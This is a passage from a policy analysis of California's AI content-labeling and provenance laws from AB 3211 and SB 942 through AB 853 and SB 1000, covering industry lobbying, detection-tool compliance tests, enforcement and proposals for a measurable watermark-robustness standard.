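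**Overlap with SB 942** may have made AB 3211 less urgent. The Senate had given SB 942 its final approval two days earlier, so the largest AI companies would have to mark their output in any case. But SB 942 did not cover platforms or cameras, and there is no sign that its author, Becker, saw AB 3211 as a rival. He voted for AB 3211 in the Senate Appropriations Committee on August 15.

**Lack of time** is a plausible reason AB 3211 failed. The Senate's packet for August 31 contained about 80 measures, and the Assembly would have had to approve the Senate's changes to the bill before midnight. But the bill had been waiting since August 26, so Senate leaders could have brought it up sooner.

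Cost may also have counted against AB 3211. The Appropriations Committee warned that the Department of Technology might need tens of millions of dollars a year. The department's own estimates were much lower, at about $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that. It warned that it might have to hire consultants at two to three times the cost of its own staff, but the total would still be under $10 million. Even so, a senator who read only the first line of the committee's analysis would have seen an expensive bill in a year when the state was closing a large deficit. SB 942, by contrast, no longer gave the department any work.

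### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, dealt with catastrophic risks from AI rather than deceptive content. It required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for dangerous abilities, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* stressed. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which the Columbia Journalism Review describes as including mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. After industry criticism, Wiener dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before anything went wrong. The Legislature passed the bill in the last days of August, and Newsom vetoed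 it on September 29.

All three bills had hearings on June 18, SB 942 and SB 1047 in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*Agenda*, 2024) and AB 3211 in the Senate Judiciary Committee. But SB 1047 got most of the attention. Reuters described AB 3211 as overshadowed by it, and Ball regretted adding to this by writing so much about SB 1047 and ignoring the rest.

The lack of attention probably helped AB 3211 at first, since it passed the Assembly with terms that would have caused an outcry in a better-known bill. But it may have hurt the bill later, because if Ball had published his criticisms in April, Wicks could have made the August changes in May, and her opponents would have had three months to reconsider instead of a week. Nothing in AB 3211's official history links its failure to SB 1047.

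### Did companies prefer labeling because it was cheaper?

A cynical reading of OpenAI's position is that AI companies supported labeling because it cost them little and made them look cooperative while they fought more consequential rules. ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024) reported OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 on August 23, and within days the company was publicly backing AB 3211. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, but AB 3211 was also a state bill, and Ball expected both bills to affect companies throughout the United States.

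This view has some merit. OpenAI had already announced that it would add C2PA metadata to its images, and Adobe and Microsoft had helped found C2PA, so all three would have had to do much of the work anyway. The final AB 3211 also excluded text, which is most of what ChatGPT produces. Its largest fine was $100,000 per violation, while a developer sued under SB 1047 after a catastrophe could have faced far larger sums.

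But the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI supported AB 3211 because of SB 1047. Its support became public just after the amendments of August 22 and 23, which would have been a good reason to support the bill even without SB 1047.

The industry also acted as if labeling would be a burden. Its main trade groups fought both labeling bills in June, became neutral on the narrower one only after further changes, and apparently never accepted the broader one. Not every AI company opposed SB 1047, either. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

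The companies' positions may be better explained by how much of the burden of complying would have fallen on them. Much of AB 3211's burden fell on social networks, search engines and camera makers, and OpenAI was none of these in 2024. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, represented companies that would have had to label billions of posts. Microsoft fits this explanation less well, because it owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing, both of which AB 3211 would probably have covered.

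Newsom's decisions fit the industry's wishes. He signed SB 942 on September 19, when the trade groups were neutral on it, and vetoed SB 1047 ten days later. In his veto message, he gave different reasons, objecting that SB 1047 singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 942 also exempted smaller companies, but it measured size by a system's number of users rather than its training cost.

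## What has happened to the law since, and does it work?

In 2025 Wicks tried again with AB 853, which Newsom approved on October 13. The bill amended SB 942 instead of creating a separate law, and it brought back milder versions of AB 3211's rules for platforms, recording devices and sites that host AI models. It also delayed SB 942's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly's final vote, explains that the delay would align the law with the European Union's AI Act.

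### What AB 853 revived and what it left out

From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data in a widely adopted format. They must tell users whether they found any, name the AI system or device that made the content, and let users inspect the details. AB 853 also forbids them to knowingly strip such data, as far as technically feasible. The forum that removed the metadata from the fake picture of a collapsed bridge would have to stop doing so if it had more than two million monthly users.

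Hosting sites come under the law on the same day, and makers of recording devices follow on January 1, 2028.

| | AB 3211, August 23, 2024 version | AB 853 |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms | Label synthetic content, and label uploads without data "unknown provenance" | Show whether provenance data is available, let users inspect it, don't knowingly strip it |
| Platform reports | Yearly, on deceptive synthetic content | None |
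| Hosting sites | Offer only systems that let their providers attach marks | Don't knowingly offer systems that fail to add latent disclosures |
| New devices | Offer marks as an option | Add marks by default, but let users choose |
| Older devices | Software update where feasible and secure | No duty |
| Testing of marks | Before release, with reports to the state | None |
| Tools for removing marks | Banned | No ban |
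| Penalty | Up to $100,000 per violation | $5,000 per violation, each day separate except for hosting sites |

Dropping the "unknown provenance" label removed the part of AB 3211 that platforms had most reason to fear. A platform must still tell users whether provenance data is available, but it could probably do this with a small icon instead of a warning on nearly every post.

AB 853 is stricter on devices than AB 3211 was. Most people leave default settings alone, so marking by default should produce many more marked photographs than an option users have to find and switch on. The required data is limited to the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time, which reduces the privacy risk. But the rule applies only to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from 2028. People keep phones and cameras for years, so unmarked photographs will still be ordinary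 well into the 2030s.

The Assembly passed AB 853 by 58 to 2 in June 2025. Amendments on September 5 postponed the platform and device rules and exempted advertising networks. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' list of opponents that month still included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and now also the Consumer Technology Association and the Recording Industry Association of America. NetChoice, the Chamber of Commerce and Oakland Privacy, which had all opposed AB 3211, were not on it.

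TechNet (2025) called it premature to add requirements before SB 942 had taken effect. This was a reasonable objection, since nobody yet knew how well the first set of marks would work. But camera makers got more than two years' notice, and waiting for results from SB 942 would have delayed their requirements further.

Newsom seems to have shared some of the industry's doubts. In his signing message, he mentioned "implementation challenges that could lead to unintended consequences" and encouraged the Legislature to pass a follow-up bill in 2026, before the law took effect (quoted in O'Melveny, *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI*, 2025).

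### The start in August 2026

The law took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's transparency rules. (Becker's announcement gives August 1.) The two sets of rules are similar, but California's duties applied at once to every provider above the million-user threshold. In the EU, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, 82 companies had signed the part of a European code of practice that commits them to building a detector, while other providers had until December 2 to make their content detectable in some way.

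Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the three academics who chaired the European working group on marking. They said the California law played an "instrumental role" in their negotiations and described the two sets of rules as aligned. Alignment matters to companies because they would rather build one marking system than two.

In KQED's *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law*, Becker said that anyone would be able to put a file into a verifier, such as C2PA's, and determine whether it was AI-generated. This overstates what verifiers can do, because a file without a readable mark may still be AI-generated. In the same article, Stephen Sharp Queener, a researcher at Starling Lab, expected the 2027 rules for platforms to have a larger effect than the first phase, if officials enforce them.

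### Which companies had a detection tool?

The best evidence on compliance comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS. In August 2026 they looked for public detection tools at 13 companies that appeared to exceed California's threshold, according to the web-traffic firms Semrush and Similarweb. They checked Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. They left out Anthropic, which does not generate photorealistic images or video.

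Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public tool. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognized all the images made by that company's AI.

These are poor results for a law that companies had almost two years to prepare for, but they don't prove seven violations. The traffic figures are outside estimates, and the companies know their real numbers. A tool could also exist but be hard to find. And a detector would fail the "all images" test whether it missed one image out of dozens or most of them, so the test is a poor measure of how often the tools go wrong.

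Oscar Gonzalez reported the findings in Compliance Week that month as a sign that some companies were not following the law. His article relies on Indicator's tests, so it does not independently confirm them.

Four of the companies clearly had public tools by September. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, describes them and their limits:

- Google lets anyone ask its Gemini chatbot whether an image or video carries a SynthID watermark. The check failed on a photograph of a screen that showed a Google AI image.
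- OpenAI's page accepted still images and audio but not video. The law requires a tool to cover video that the provider's system makes, so this looks like a gap.
- Meta's tool looks for the company's own watermark, Content Seal. In July, Reuters found that it missed some of Meta's AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.
- TikTok had a preview site for content from TikTok, CapCut and other tools made by its parent company, ByteDance.

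The problem with Meta's tool is the most worrying of these. SB 942 called for marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but people often crop pictures without meaning to hide anything. If the watermark doesn't survive cropping, someone who wants to remove it is unlikely to need special software.

*Missing the Mark*, an earlier study published by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig in March 2025, found adequate watermarking in only 19 of 50 widely used AI image generators (38 percent). This shows that voluntary marking had not become the norm by then. The sample included smaller systems that SB 942 did not yet cover. The results can't be compared with Indicator's to measure progress, because the researchers looked for marks in images while Indicator looked for public tools. Even if the same study were repeated, it would be hard to isolate the effect of California's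 law, since the EU's rules started on the same day.

### Enforcement so far

No lawsuit under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office did investigate and sue OpenAI, but not over content marking. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) concerns security incidents involving OpenAI's models, though it mentions the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general. The resulting lawsuit, which the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced in November, accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

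A shortage of staff may be one reason for the apparent lack of enforcement. In 2025 the state's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing AB 853 would require two more lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary and cost up to about $1 million, which it said it could not cover from its existing budget. City attorneys and county counsels can also sue, but the penalties are modest. A provider that offered no tool from August 2 to the end of November would owe $605,000 at the daily rate.

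Prosecutors also had reason to wait in August and September, because the Legislature was about to change the rules.

### SB 1000 rewrites the duties

Becker's SB 1000 was the follow-up Newsom had asked for. (An unrelated 2024 bill by Senator Angelique Ashby has the same number.) Becker intended it to pass before August 2, but the Assembly did not vote on it until August 25, when it passed 72 to 0. It became law on September 30, 2026, and took effect immediately. Providers therefore had to comply with the original terms for about two months.

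SB 1000 also protects providers from suits over duties that no longer exist. If an official had already sued over conduct the new version allows, such as failing to offer a visible label, the case could not continue. A provider without any tool is not protected, because the new version still requires one.

The law no longer has a user threshold, so anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California is now a covered provider. According to CalMatters, Becker argued that marking costs little compared with developing a model, and Senate staff added that the change would reach people who download and modify open models. Becker's argument is convincing for a startup that trains its own model, but much less so for a hobbyist who modifies someone else's model over a weekend and posts the result.

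The change also makes AB 853's rule for hosting sites apply to many more models. Under the old threshold, a site could argue that it was allowed to host a little-used model because that model had no duty to add marks. That argument will no longer work from January 2027. A site such as Hugging Face could then be liable for hosting any image model that it knows does not add latent disclosures. This is close to the early AB 3211 rule that critics said would seriously hamper open models. The word "knowingly" limits the liability, since a site that hosts a vast number of models will not have examined most of them.

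Providers also no longer have to offer **the optional visible label**, though they still may. In a statement in the Assembly privacy committee's June 2026 analysis, Becker warned that visible labels suggest that everything without one is authentic. Senate staff mentioned concerns that people could easily fake the labels.

ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, gave a more alarming reason. It cited reports that pedophiles label real abuse images as AI-generated, hoping investigators will turn to other cases first. That is a good reason for investigators to distrust labels, but a weaker one for deleting the duty, because a criminal can type "AI-generated" on a picture whether or not OpenAI offers a label.

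CITED, the sponsor of AB 3211 and AB 853, objected to the deletion. It considered visible labels the most accessible way for people to learn where content came from, and noted that Washington State had just adopted a similar law that kept them. CITED is right about accessibility, but the people most likely to deceive others could always decline the label. The deletion mainly hurts honest users and viewers who see those users' pictures after someone else has reposted them.

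**The AI detection tool** is now called a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool only reads marks. It may now show personal information with the person's consent, which helps artists who want credit for their work.

A provider can also meet the duty by directing users to a third party's tool, as long as that tool complies with the law, can read the provider's marks and is easy to find from the provider's system. This helps small providers cope with the loss of the threshold. It might help the public even more, because if many providers chose the same tool, someone with a suspicious picture could check it for all of their marks at once.

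**The latent disclosure** now has to indicate whether the system created the content or altered it. Altered content needs one unless the change is a "minor modification", such as changing color or brightness, sharpening, resizing or cropping. CITED wanted more precise descriptions of these changes, with some reason. Cropping can change what a picture appears to show, for example by cutting out the person someone is pointing a gun at.

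The disclosure must also comply with or work with widely recognized industry standards. Becker said that AB 853 requires platforms to read provenance data only if it is in a standard format, so a provider using a private format could have complied with SB 942 even if no platform showed its marks to users. He overstated the problem a little, because SB 942 already called for disclosures "consistent with" accepted standards, but the new wording is firmer.

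### Licensees, assistive technology and the lack of opposition

SB 942 required providers to revoke the license of anyone who removed a system's ability to add marks. Under SB 1000, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rules has 72 hours to either end the license or notify the licensee. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee doesn't report, or admits it did neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General.

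Providers still don't have to look for violations, but the new procedure avoids the dispute over whether anyone can revoke an open-source license. SB 1000 also seems to expose licensees to the $5,000 penalty for the first time, because it deleted the separate clause that had let officials seek only a court order and legal fees.

Disability Rights California raised a problem that nobody seems to have considered in 2024. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. Marking their words as synthetic misrepresents who is speaking and could reveal a disability. The group asked for an exemption for such audio tools. Becker feared that bad actors would exploit one, so he chose to have the latent disclosure indicate whether a system is mainly assistive technology.

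The final bill exempts such systems until 2029 and then imposes that requirement. Until then, a provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 a day. The delay helps, but the 2029 rule does not resolve the privacy concern, because a mark identifying a voice as the product of assistive technology reveals more about the speaker than one that only identifies it as AI-generated.

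SB 1000 had no registered opposition, a change from 2024. TechNet took a "support if amended" position and praised the bill for preferring latent disclosures to "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". It asked for an exemption for business customers, looser limits on the data that providers could use to improve their tools, and direct duties for licensees. It largely got the last of these. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that SB 1000 also narrowed the entertainment exemption to video games, removing television, streaming and films.

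### Should the law set a measurable standard?

After both amendments, the law still doesn't define "extraordinarily difficult to remove". If an official sued Meta over the cropped images, Meta could argue that no feasible watermark survives heavy cropping, and the official could reply that Google's does better. A judge would have to decide the case even though the law doesn't specify how much cropping a mark must survive, or how often.

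A measurable standard would fill this gap. It could require, for example, that a provider's tool recognize 95 percent of the provider's images after someone crops out half of each one, while wrongly flagging no more than one in a million images from elsewhere. The second number matters as much as the first, because a provider could otherwise catch more of its own images by letting the tool wrongly flag more of everyone else's. AB 3211's testing duty would at least have produced public-sector records of how marks performed, whereas without something similar, only journalists are checking, with a few hundred tests.

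Industry groups argue for leaving the method open because any detailed rule would soon be out of date. The Consumer Technology Association warned that AB 853 "risks freezing innovation in place", and TechNet argued that fixed mandates would undermine C2PA's unfinished work on standards. SB 942's history partly supports them, since Becker conceded less than two years after it passed that it no longer accurately described the leading techniques. SB 1000's findings accordingly call for adaptive legislation that does not favor one technology.

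However, this is mostly an argument against prescribing a technique. A rule that required only that the mark survive would let a provider use a watermark, signed metadata or a method not yet invented. The more serious difficulties are practical. Companies might design their marks to survive only the edits in the official test, and someone would have to keep the test up to date. Since SB 1000, very small providers would also bear the cost, although they could use a marking system that a larger company had already tested.

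California has so far left standards to industry bodies, mainly C2PA. Their specifications can settle whether one company's software can read another's marks. They are less useful for deciding whether a mark is hard enough to remove, and C2PA's founders include companies that the law regulates. The Consumer Technology Association has also published a standard. If both count as widely recognized, a provider could follow one while a platform reads only the other.

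Differences between laws add to the uncertainty. The review by Fábrega and colleagues found inconsistent terms across the laws, which suggests that a company could build a mark that satisfies one government and still not know whether it satisfies another. The review compares legal texts with what the technology can do, so it can't show whether companies comply.
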